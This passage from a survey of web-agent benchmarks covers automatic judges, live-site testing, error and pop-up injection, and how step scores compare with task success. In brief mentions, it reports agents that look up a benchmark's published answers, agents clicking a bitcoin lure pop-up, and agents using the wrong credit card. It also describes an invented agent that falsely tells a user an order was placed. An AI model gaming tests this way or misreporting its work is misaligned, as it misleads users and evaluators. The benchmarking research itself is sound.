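One task is to find the unresolved issue with the most comments in that week's top trending project on GitHub. The answer changes from week to week, so WebArena's method of comparing answers with stored ones wouldn't work. Instead, at least two people judged each run from the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

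Human judging is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge called WebJudge. It works in three stages:

1. A language model lists the key requirements in the task, such as a location and a minimum rating for a restaurant.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score at least 3, which avoids overloading the model.
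3. The model decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because it may contain invented content. The drawback is that an agent could pass a task while giving the user a wrong answer. For example, one task is to find the baggage allowance for economy class on Qatar Airways, and an agent that opens the right page could pass even if it then tells the user the wrong weight.

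WebJudge's rules also restrict how the agent can do the task. If the user wants to see products under $50, an agent that filters for products under $25 fails. So does an agent that types all the requirements into a search box, because this doesn't guarantee that every result meets them. Under WebArena's test of functional correctness, by contrast, the agent can usually choose how to do the task.

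With o4-mini as the judging model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average, partly because its errors cancel out. For Operator, people counted 184 successes and WebJudge counted 175, but they disagreed on about 49 of the 300 runs. WebJudge must therefore have rejected about 29 runs that people counted as successes and accepted about 20 that they counted as failures.

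### The 2025 results

The next table gives the human-judged success rates. The breakdown by difficulty comes mainly from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page, which tracks published scores. Operator's medium and hard scores are derived from the averages Xue and colleagues report.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 83.1% | 58.0% | 43.2% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% |
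| SeeAct, with GPT-4o | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% |
| Browser Use, with GPT-4o | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Agent-E, with GPT-4o | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 28.0% |

On Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use scored about 60 points below its reported WebVoyager score, and Operator scored almost 30 points below its own. The two agents had scored about the same on WebVoyager, but Operator succeeded twice as often on the new tasks.

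Harder tasks are only one possible reason for these drops. Browser Use's developers had relied on WebVoyager's automatic judge, while people judged the new results. The new test also discouraged Google searches and limited Browser Use to 25 steps. Xue and colleagues didn't test how much each change contributed.

SeeAct, a fairly simple agent from early 2024, scored one to three points higher than Browser Use, Agent-E and Claude Computer Use 3.5, though gaps this small could easily be due to chance. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all used the same version of GPT-4o in this test, so their similar scores suggest that the newer programs around the model brought no measurable gain. The models themselves were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 came out four months after the version of Claude 3.5 in the table and scored almost twice as high.

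About 58% of Operator's mistakes involved filters and sorting. For example, when the user wanted used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012. But it was good at noticing mistakes. In a search for black blazers, it selected blue by accident, then corrected it. This care made it slow. Its successful runs took 2.6 times as many steps as a person needed, and some difficult tasks took up to 44 minutes.

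### Scores since then

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared nine benchmarks by cost as well as accuracy. Online-Mind2Web was the most expensive, at over $450 per evaluation on average, while the cheapest cost $13. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

In results from October 2025, SeeAct with GPT-5 completed 42.3% of tasks for $171, and Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% for $1,577. They differ by only seven tasks, and each agent was run only once. GPT-5 did much worse in Browser Use, at 32.0%, so the best program depends on the model.

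Since 5 October 2026, the leaderboard's page, *Online Mind2Web*, has carried a warning that a software error exactly doubled some of the reported costs. The warning doesn't identify which ones. Even if the error doubled only the Browser Use figure, that agent would still have cost more than four times as much as SeeAct.

The leaderboard has stopped adding new models, so its scores are now well out of date. The best agents succeed on about 97% of the tasks:

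| Agent | Score | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff, by Hark | 97.7% | People, through Careerflow |
| Navigator n1.5, by Yutori | 97.3% | People, through Careerflow and the OSU NLP Group |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | A language model set up by Browser Use |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | OpenAI, using an automatic judge |

The first score comes from Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Careerflow, the company that provides the benchmark's official human evaluation, charges agent developers $3,500 to judge all 300 runs, with several reviewers per run. Its page also mentions a perfect score for an agent called Blink, which isn't in the main table. Blink's developers reported the score after Careerflow had reviewed the runs.

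Yutori (2026), the developer of Navigator n1.5, reported its score in a May 2026 announcement. Yutori first measured 94.5%, and outside reviewers raised this to 97.3%. The revision amounts to about eight tasks, while Handoff and Navigator n1.5 are only one task apart, so their order means very little.

The two lower scores in the table, which Steel.dev collected in April 2026, are harder to check. OpenAI hasn't published the runs behind the GPT-5.4 score, and Browser Use wrote its own judge.

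The choice of judge can change the ranking. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports both human scores, from the company Halluminate, and WebJudge scores. In Steel.dev's list of the results, human judges scored Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% and Claude 4.5 at 55.0%, while WebJudge put Claude ahead, at 59.3% to Gemini's 57.3%. Yutori's own agent at the time scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. The gaps between human and WebJudge scores reach 14 points, compared with an average of 3.8 in the original study.

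For this reason, the OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which maintains the benchmark, ranks scores from human and automatic evaluation separately. It also asks developers not to train their agents on the tasks.

The mix of task difficulties has changed slightly. Xue and colleagues promised to replace any tasks that stopped working. Handoff failed seven tasks, all of medium difficulty, and scored 95.04% at that level, which means it was tested on 141 medium tasks, two fewer than the original 143.

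Such small changes can't explain a rise from 61% to 97%, and people judged the agents' runs for both scores. Agents have clearly become much better at these tasks. However, the tasks have been public since 2025, so developers may have tuned their agents to them, as with WebArena. A score near 100% also leaves almost no room to distinguish the best agents.

### Pages that fail to load

Online-Mind2Web can't control when a website breaks, so two agents may face different problems on the same task. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues caused such problems deliberately by placing a program called a proxy between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay a page or replace it with an error message. Neither the website nor the agent has to change, so the method works on live sites as well as copies.

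One study tested agents based on GPT-4o on WebVoyager, WebArena and REAL, a set of 112 tasks on replicas of popular sites. Some tests included a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No added errors | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |
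| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |

On WebVoyager, a network error stopped the agent almost completely, although refreshing the page would have fixed it. Server errors did less damage there because the agent's software sends it to Google when a page fails, and it can continue from Google.

The instruction restored almost all of the lost success on WebVoyager, so the agent could recover but didn't try to without being told. The instruction helped less on WebArena, where many runs still ended early. On REAL, the changes amount to one or two tasks and could be due to chance.

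Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up to REAL that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of the 112 tasks. One agent then searched the unrelated site for a laptop, as if it were still on the shopping site.

All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may handle errors and pop-ups much better. The results are still a good reason to test how agents handle both, because a benchmark on reliable websites would have missed these failures.

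### 800 websites, including specialist ones

Online-Mind2Web uses popular consumer sites. *WebRetriever*, from July 2026, covers 800 live websites in eight sectors, including finance, healthcare and industrial manufacturing. Industry experts, managers, analysts and students wrote its 1,550 tasks, some of which require professional knowledge.

The benchmark has three versions, called protocols. Protocol I checks whether the agent reaches the right page. Protocol II does the same but gives the agent a manual for the task. In Protocol III, the agent also has to find the requested information on the page and report it correctly. The table gives success rates as judged by people.

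| Agent | Protocol I: reach the page | Protocol II: reach it with a manual | Protocol III: report the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| Browser Use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 16.5% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| Agent-E | 11.6% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| SeeAct | 9.2% | 17.1% | 6.0% |
| Average | 21.1% | 29.2% | 11.8% |

The average of 21.1% is low partly because it includes several older agents. Even the best two use models from 2025, so the average doesn't show how the agents that now score 97% on Online-Mind2Web would do on these sites.

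Adding manuals raised Gemini's success rate on the Protocol I tasks only from 40.9% to 49.2%, according to the benchmark's automatic judge. Annotators and a language model had produced the manuals from successful runs on the same tasks, so Gemini failed about half the tasks even with a description of a route that works. The agents presumably made mistakes in carrying out the instructions, such as setting a filter incorrectly.

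Protocol III tests whether agents report the right information, which Online-Mind2Web does not. On Protocol III's 100 tasks, Gemini reached the right page 43% of the time but reported the right information only 21% of the time. For Claude, the figures were 34% and 16%. Both agents gave wrong or missing information about half the times they reached the right page. A user who asks for a baggage allowance needs the correct number, so a score for reaching the page can seriously overstate how useful an agent is.

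The WebRetriever study also shows that a judge's accuracy depends on the tasks. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 75.1% of these runs, about ten points less than on its own benchmark. The new automatic judge, NavEval, also reads the requests the browser sends to the website. These can show which filter the agent applied even when the screenshot doesn't. NavEval agreed with people on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge using the same language model.

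### The cost of testing on live sites

Tests on live websites need constant maintenance. Nearly half of the old Mind2Web tasks that Xue and colleagues checked had problems, and the tasks that replaced them will become outdated too. If a shop redesigns its pages between two tests, the second agent faces a different task, and nobody can repeat the first test on the old pages.

Websites can also block agents. Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites that do, so its score doesn't measure how well agents perform on a part of the web where users may want help. If it included those sites, the score would partly measure how well agents avoid detection.

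Testers can't reset a live site, and a purchase or message there affects real people. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents used the wrong credit card in flight-booking tests. That mistake is harmless in a simulation but would cost someone money on an airline's website.

An agent on the open web can find a benchmark's published answers instead of working them out. Kapoor and colleagues found eight such cases on AssistantBench, another benchmark with tasks on live websites.

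### Training on copies of real sites

Copies of websites avoid most of these problems, but WebArena has only a few, and they took a lot of work to build. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the process and had copied 244 websites by October 2026.

One program explores the real site and records its pages, its images and what happens after each action. It then builds a working copy that testers can reset. A separate program compares the copy with the recordings and reports any differences. The first program uses the recordings to repair the copy, or returns to the real site to record more if they don't show how the site should behave. Among sites with surviving cost records, the median cost is about $1.60, excluding some expenses.

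A copy of a website can look right without working fully. Xie and colleagues compared their WebAnything copies of five sites with those from WebHarbor, a project in which people help build the copies. Reviewers who didn't know which was which judged the WebAnything page closer to the original in 12 of 14 cases and the other two as ties. But the WebAnything copies passed only 63% of the functional tests, while WebHarbor's passed 77%.

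The copies still proved useful for training. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 5,856 recorded runs and then tested it on three other benchmarks:

- On REAL, it completed 31 of 91 tasks, up from 22. With so few tasks, this gain could be partly chance.
- On the easy part of Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, the average share of requirements it met rose from 19.7% to 26.0%. It completed four of 44 tasks in full, up from two.
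- On WebArena-Verified, its success rate rose from 16.4% to 29.7%, which is too large a gain to be chance.

The WebArena-Verified result is the strongest evidence that the training helped on other websites, but the gain was uneven. Success on tasks that change something on a site rose from 10.5% to 42.0%, while success on tasks that ask for information fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. The 12.0% rate is low in large part because the trained model gave answers in the wrong format. When Xie and colleagues ignored the format, its success rate on these tasks was 32.3%. They didn't rescore the untrained model this way, so it is unclear whether training made the model better at finding information.

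## The same agent scored by different benchmarks

Suppose a user buys a backpack with the help of a human assistant, and software records the session. The user sends three messages. The assistant takes nine browser actions and writes three replies, which makes twelve steps to score.

| User's message | Assistant's browser actions | Assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Find me a black laptop backpack." | Click the search box; type "black laptop backpack"; click "Search" | "Here are the results." |
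| "It has to be waterproof. Open the cheapest one." | Tick "Waterproof"; sort by price; open the first product | "This one costs 45 dollars." |
| "Buy it in the large size." | Choose "Large"; click "Add to cart"; click "Place order" | "I've placed the order." |

This invented session goes slightly further than those in WebLINX, where the annotators stopped before any purchase.

Two agents attempt the same job. Agent A gets eight of the nine browser actions right, but it ticks "Water bottle pocket" instead of "Waterproof". It also words all three replies differently from the reference, for example "I found several backpacks" instead of "Here are the results". On a working copy of the shop, Agent A notices the mistake, corrects the filter, and orders the right backpack.

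Agent B matches the recording exactly until the last browser action, where it clicks "Save for later" instead of "Place order". It then tells the user that it has placed the order, but the working shop has no order. In the static test, agent B gets full marks for this false message because the human assistant wrote the same words.

| Scoring method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the recording, as in WebLINX, with zero for a differently worded reply | 8/12 | 11/12 |
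| The same, but with replies judged by meaning | 11/12 | 11/12 |
| Turn success, as in MT-Mind2Web | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Final result, as in WebArena | 1 | 0 |

WebLINX would score agent A's replies slightly above zero because they share some letters with the recorded replies. Turn success covers only browser actions, since agents in MT-Mind2Web don't write replies. Agent A fails the second user turn and agent B fails the third.

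Three of the four points agent A loses are for wording. Restoring them would only bring it level with agent B, so marking the replies differently couldn't put agent A ahead. The rest of the reversal comes from counting every step equally, even though agent A's mistake only adds two clicks and agent B's leaves the user without the backpack. The static test also can't show that agent A would correct its mistake, because the test moves the agent back to the recorded page.

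Scoring only the final result also leaves out how close an agent came to success. Agent B was one click away, but it gets the same zero as an agent that never finds the search box. A check of the final result can also be wrong, as some of WebArena's checks are.

### How well step scores predict results on working sites

Reversals like this happen with real models. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to operate graphical interfaces, reports results for many models on recorded Mind2Web steps and on the live tasks of Online-Mind2Web. The table gives some of these results. The live scores are averages from two automatic judges, and the GPT models used the UGround model to find where to click.

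| Model | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 40.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.4% | 4.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched the recorded steps nearly nine percentage points more often than GPT-4o but completed far fewer live tasks. GPT-4o led by more than ten points on the live tasks under both judges, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

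Thirteen models have both scores. The rank correlation between the scores, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, is about 0.57. Without the three GPT models, it rises to about 0.82. The step score is therefore a better guide to the other score among models of a similar kind. It seems to underrate the GPT models, perhaps because they more often take a valid route that differs from the recorded one.

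Yang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on an agent's chance of completing a task. For a task of $H$ steps, the probability of success $J$ satisfies

$$J \geq 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

Here $M$ is the probability that the agent picks the recorded action, and $\eta$ is the probability that it picks another action that would also work. $C$ is the largest ratio, across all pages, of how often the agent visits a page to how often the recordings do, and it is at least 1. A step score measures only $M$, so two agents with the same step score can have very different chances of success if one uses more valid alternatives or strays further from the recorded pages.

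The limit is loose. For a nine-step task with $C = 1$, an agent whose actions are valid 95% of the time has a guaranteed success rate of

$$1 - 9 \times 0.05 = 55\%.$$

If eight of nine actions are valid, the guarantee falls to zero. The formula also assumes that the agent never reaches a page missing from the recordings. Agent A's wrong filter leads to such a page, so the formula doesn't cover the recovery that makes agent A successful.

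#### Recovery and written reasoning

An agent can do better on a working system than on recordings because it can recover from a failed step, whereas on recordings one failed step fails the whole task. *UItron* (2025), which introduces another model for operating interfaces, gives this explanation for the model's higher task success in an interactive test.

Recovery takes extra steps, so it helps less when the step limit is tight. *OpenCUA* (2025) found a clear positive relationship between step scores and task success under a 15-step limit. Its recorded test of 100 computer tasks also accepts several valid actions at each step, which avoids penalising some alternative routes.

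Some changes to an agent barely affect its step score but greatly affect how often it completes tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning before each action. The version without reasoning matched slightly more Mind2Web steps (43.4% versus 42.7%), but its success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of interactive phone tasks, was much lower (12.2% versus 25.2%). Part of this mismatch comes from comparing websites with phones, since the step score on recorded phone tasks was also lower without reasoning (48.7% versus 55.8%).

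#### Training for a high step score

Training an agent to maximise its step score can make the score a worse predictor of success on full tasks. Yang and colleagues compared saved versions of their models from different points in training. The correlation between step scores on recorded phone tasks and success on AndroidWorld was 0.89 for versions trained with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and 0.63 for versions trained without it. Without the penalty, the training reward kept rising while performance on both tests got worse.

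#### Keeping the agent's own history

Another problem with recordings is that the agent receives a history of someone else's actions, without the notes and reasoning it would have written itself. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a partial solution in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. When the model's action matches the recording, their test adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history. Otherwise, it adds the recorded action.

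Across six models, ordinary step scores explained about half of the variation in AndroidWorld success ($R^2 = 0.48$), with a rank correlation of 0.66. Scores from the new test were more closely related to success. *UI-S1* (2025) reports a similar improvement with its own measure of this kind, using four interactive tests that include MiniWoB++.

Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and Qu and colleagues don't consider their test a substitute for an interactive one. Their test would still give agents A and B the same score on their nine browser actions, because it returns an agent to the recorded path after every mismatch.

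### When step scores are still useful

Step scores suit developers who are still improving an agent and want to compare many versions of it, because the tests can be faster to run. In tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues recorded 4.5 hours of total computing time for WebLINX, including 0.1 hours for the software that supplied the pages. WebArena took 18.6 hours, including 11.6 for operating the websites.

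The difference is larger in practice, because testers can run many WebLINX steps at once. On WebArena, they can run only two to four tasks at a time, since one task's changes may interfere with another.

The saving in model fees is smaller. The WebLINX test cost about $105 and the WebArena test about $139. WebLINX cost more per step, about 4 cents compared with 2.5 cents, because the model still has to read a large page each time.

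*WebRetriever* also notes that recorded pages allow faster testing and broader coverage but reveal little about how an agent explores a site or copes with changes.

A step score can also show progress in an agent that completes almost no tasks. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched 23.4% of Mind2Web steps but completed only 0.8% of the tasks in a version of WebArena-Lite. A developer could make this model noticeably better at choosing buttons before its success rate changed.

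Success rates can also hide differences between strong models on harder tests. WorkArena is a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform, and the standard test for its hardest level, L3, has 235 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed one and every other model tested completed none, so success rates can't show which of the others came closest.

A developer who uses step scores in this way still needs to run the final versions on working websites, because step scores alone would rank a version like agent B first.

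### BrowserGym: six models on the same benchmarks

Published scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because the software around the model usually differs too. In December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues published what they describe as the first large experiment to run the same agent on many web benchmarks. BrowserGym made this possible by giving all the benchmarks one interface. The agent always receives the same kinds of information, such as the page, open tabs and chat, and issues the same kinds of command, such as clicking an element or sending a message.

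Each benchmark has its own tasks and step limit, which is 10 steps for MiniWoB++, 30 for WebArena and one for WebLINX. The experiment used five random versions of each MiniWoB++ task type, all the WebArena tasks, and 2,650 of the 31,586 one-step WebLINX tasks. No user replies to the agent in any of the three benchmarks.

Only the agent's language model changes. The agent reads the accessibility tree, writes out its reasoning before each action, and keeps a record of all its earlier reasoning. It gets up to four attempts to write a command the software can read.

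The next table gives success rates in percent, except for WebLINX, whose score measures similarity to the recorded action. In AssistantBench, the agent has to answer research questions using the live web.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | 69.8 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 56.6 |
| WebArena | 36.2 | 31.4 | 28.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
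| WorkArena L1 | 56.4 | 45.5 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| WorkArena L2 | 39.1 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| AssistantBench | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| WebLINX | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |

#### Does the ranking hold?

The models rank in mostly the same order across the interactive benchmarks. Claude is first or second on all of them, Llama 70B is fifth, and GPT-4o mini is last. A few neighbouring models swap places, such as GPT-4o, which is ahead of o1-mini on WebArena but behind it on MiniWoB++. In every swap, the gap on at least one of the two benchmarks is small enough to be due to chance.

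WebLINX is the exception, because GPT-4o mini scores higher than both Llama models there. It leads Llama 405B by 3.7 points on WebLINX but trails it by 8.0 points on MiniWoB++, 6.6 on WebArena and 16.3 on WorkArena L1. Each of these differences is at least about three times its standard error. Someone who chose between these two models by their WebLINX scores would pick the one that completes fewer tasks on the other three benchmarks.

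Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues don't explain this reversal. Both Llama models score lower on WebLINX than all the OpenAI models, which suggests that the gap comes more from a habit the Llama models share, such as how readily they write to the user, than from a difference in ability. WebLINX penalises agents, such as agent A, whose habits differ from the annotators'.

VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with tasks that involve images, also clearly reversed the ranking, with GPT-4o scoring 26.7% and Claude 21.0%. The agent received screenshots only in this test, so the result probably reflects how well the two models interpret images.

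Even where benchmarks rank two agents in the same order, the gap between the agents varies widely. Claude's lead over GPT-4o is 6 points on MiniWoB++ and 5 on WebArena, but more than 30 on WorkArena L2. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training for computer use may explain Claude's success on L2. The L2 tasks are also longer. Claude averaged 34 steps on them, compared with 4 on MiniWoB++ and 7 on WebArena.

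#### Two attempts to order six laptops

One L2 task, in which the agent has to order six laptops with certain software, shows how the models differ over many steps. When Claude tried to tick the box for Adobe Acrobat, the box's label blocked the click. Claude read the error message, clicked the label instead, and completed the order correctly.

GPT-4o tried to set the quantity to six with the wrong kind of command, and this action also failed. But its record included its earlier reasoning, and at the next step it wrote that the quantity was now six. It then ordered one laptop.

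A one-step test like WebLINX would detect GPT-4o's wrong command, but it would not show that GPT-4o then failed to notice the error, or that Claude recovered. Each WebLINX task ends after one action, so the agent never sees an error message, and its record of earlier reasoning is always empty. The experiment therefore tests a reduced version of the agent on WebLINX.

#### Changes in a model with the same name

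GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena in this experiment, up from 23.5% a few months earlier in a very similar agent. OpenAI had updated the model in between. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have improved the model's reasoning, or that the training data may now have included parts of the public benchmark, but the WebArena score isn't enough to tell which.

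The choice of agent also affects the comparison. This experiment ranks models only within BrowserGym's general-purpose agent, which has no special features for research. The agent's best score with any model on AssistantBench was 6.9%, while the best published score at the time was about 27%.

### Newer comparisons

In later tests, models again ranked in the same order on MiniWoB++ and WebArena. The table combines Lù and Reddy's MiniWoB++ results with WebArena scores for the same models, run in BrowserGym and reported in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. The last three rows come from *WebWorld* (2026), which created training examples with a model that simulates websites.

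| Model | MiniWoB++ | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on simulated websites | 59.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 9.8% |

The training on simulated websites added about ten points on both benchmarks, but this more than doubled Qwen3-8B's success on WebArena.

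GPT-4o's MiniWoB++ score is almost the same as in the 2024 experiment, but its WebArena score is five points lower. Small differences between WebArena scores published by different research groups are therefore weak evidence about the models. Lù and Reddy tested their models on 381 WebArena tasks instead of all 812, which makes comparisons with older scores even less precise.

They ran five benchmarks through BrowserGym, but WebLINX wasn't one of them. It is therefore unclear whether WebLINX would still rank current models differently.

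#### When an improvement depends on the benchmark

*Why Generate a Click?* tested two sizes of the same agent on recorded steps from Mind2Web, on MiniWoB++ and on WebArena. The larger agent did better on all three, but its lead on WebArena was only about one point.

The paper's quick method for choosing among page elements had less consistent effects. In its more permissive setting, it raised the smaller agent's score on Mind2Web's recorded steps from new websites by 3.1 points and its WebArena success rate by 1.3 points, but lowered its MiniWoB++ success rate by 0.8 points. The WebArena gain amounts to about two of the 174 tasks and could be chance. The larger agent showed the same pattern. The method would therefore look like a clear improvement in a paper that reported only Mind2Web, but a slight decline in one that reported only MiniWoB++.

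#### Live websites

Results on live websites also depend on the kind of task. On the *AssistantBench Leaderboard*, which belongs to the same project as the Online-Mind2Web tests by Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, about twice GPT-4.1's 17.4%. These runs apparently used the Browser Use program. With the same program on Online-Mind2Web, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher, at 36.3% to GPT-5's 32.0%. That gap could be due to chance, but GPT-5 clearly didn't repeat its large lead. AssistantBench tasks require research to find an answer, while many Online-Mind2Web tasks depend on setting filters correctly.

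#### Different skills behind the same score

*Back to Basics* gives a reason for such differences. It tested ten agents on separate skills and on whole tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and Fara-1.5-4B differed by only 1.6 points in task success, but Fara was 8 points better at navigation and 6 points worse at selecting from a set of options. A benchmark would therefore favour Fara or Qwen depending on how much navigation and selection it requires.

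Overall success also predicted some skills poorly. Across the ten agents, its rank correlation was 0.96 with selecting options but only 0.21 with entering text. Dragging was the weakest skill, with a success rate of 12.4%. When agents did set a slider correctly, they often used the arrow keys or typed the value instead of dragging it. The overall average consists mostly of clicks, so a user whose work involves many sliders or drawings would learn little from it.

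### What each benchmark changes between training and testing

An agent's score also depends on how closely the test tasks resemble its training tasks. *Why Generate a Click?* measured this on WebArena. Of the 174 test tasks, 47 shared a template with a training task, differing only in details such as which product to add to the wish list. The smaller agent completed 34.8% of these tasks but only 4.2% of the other 127, while the larger agent completed 33.3% and 6.3%.

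The 47 tasks may also have been easier, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The smaller agent's score of 12.5% is an average of two very different results, neither of which involves an unfamiliar website.

WebLINX and MT-Mind2Web hold out entire websites for testing. WebLINX also tests agents on new subcategories of website, but these belong to the same eight broad categories as the training data.

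In the next table, "new" means absent from the benchmark's training data or, if the benchmark has no training data, from the developer's. The public tasks or the real websites may still appear in a general-purpose model's broader training data.

| Benchmark | What can be new at test time | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | The page instance, including names, targets and sometimes layout; the user's wording in a few tasks | The types of task, the small synthetic pages, the single message |
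| WebShop | The product the user wants and the wording of the request | The shop, its four types of page, the catalogue, the goal of buying something |
| WebArena | The task, though sometimes only the details in a familiar template | The websites, their content, the user accounts, the single message |
| WebLINX | The conversation and its wording; in some test sets the website, subcategory or region, or a user who can't see the screen | The recorded pages, the user's messages and probably the annotators |
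| MT-Mind2Web | The conversation and its wording; in some test sets the website or category | The recorded pages and the user's messages |
| AppWorld-UL | The task and the user's reply, which depends on the agent's question | The nine apps, their commands and the facts the user can reveal |
| ToolTurns | The user's replies and follow-up requests, which depend on the conversation | The collection of tools and the three-request format |
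| Online-Mind2Web | The current content and layout of the pages; the task, website or category if the agent hasn't trained on it | The published tasks, apart from replacements, and the single message |
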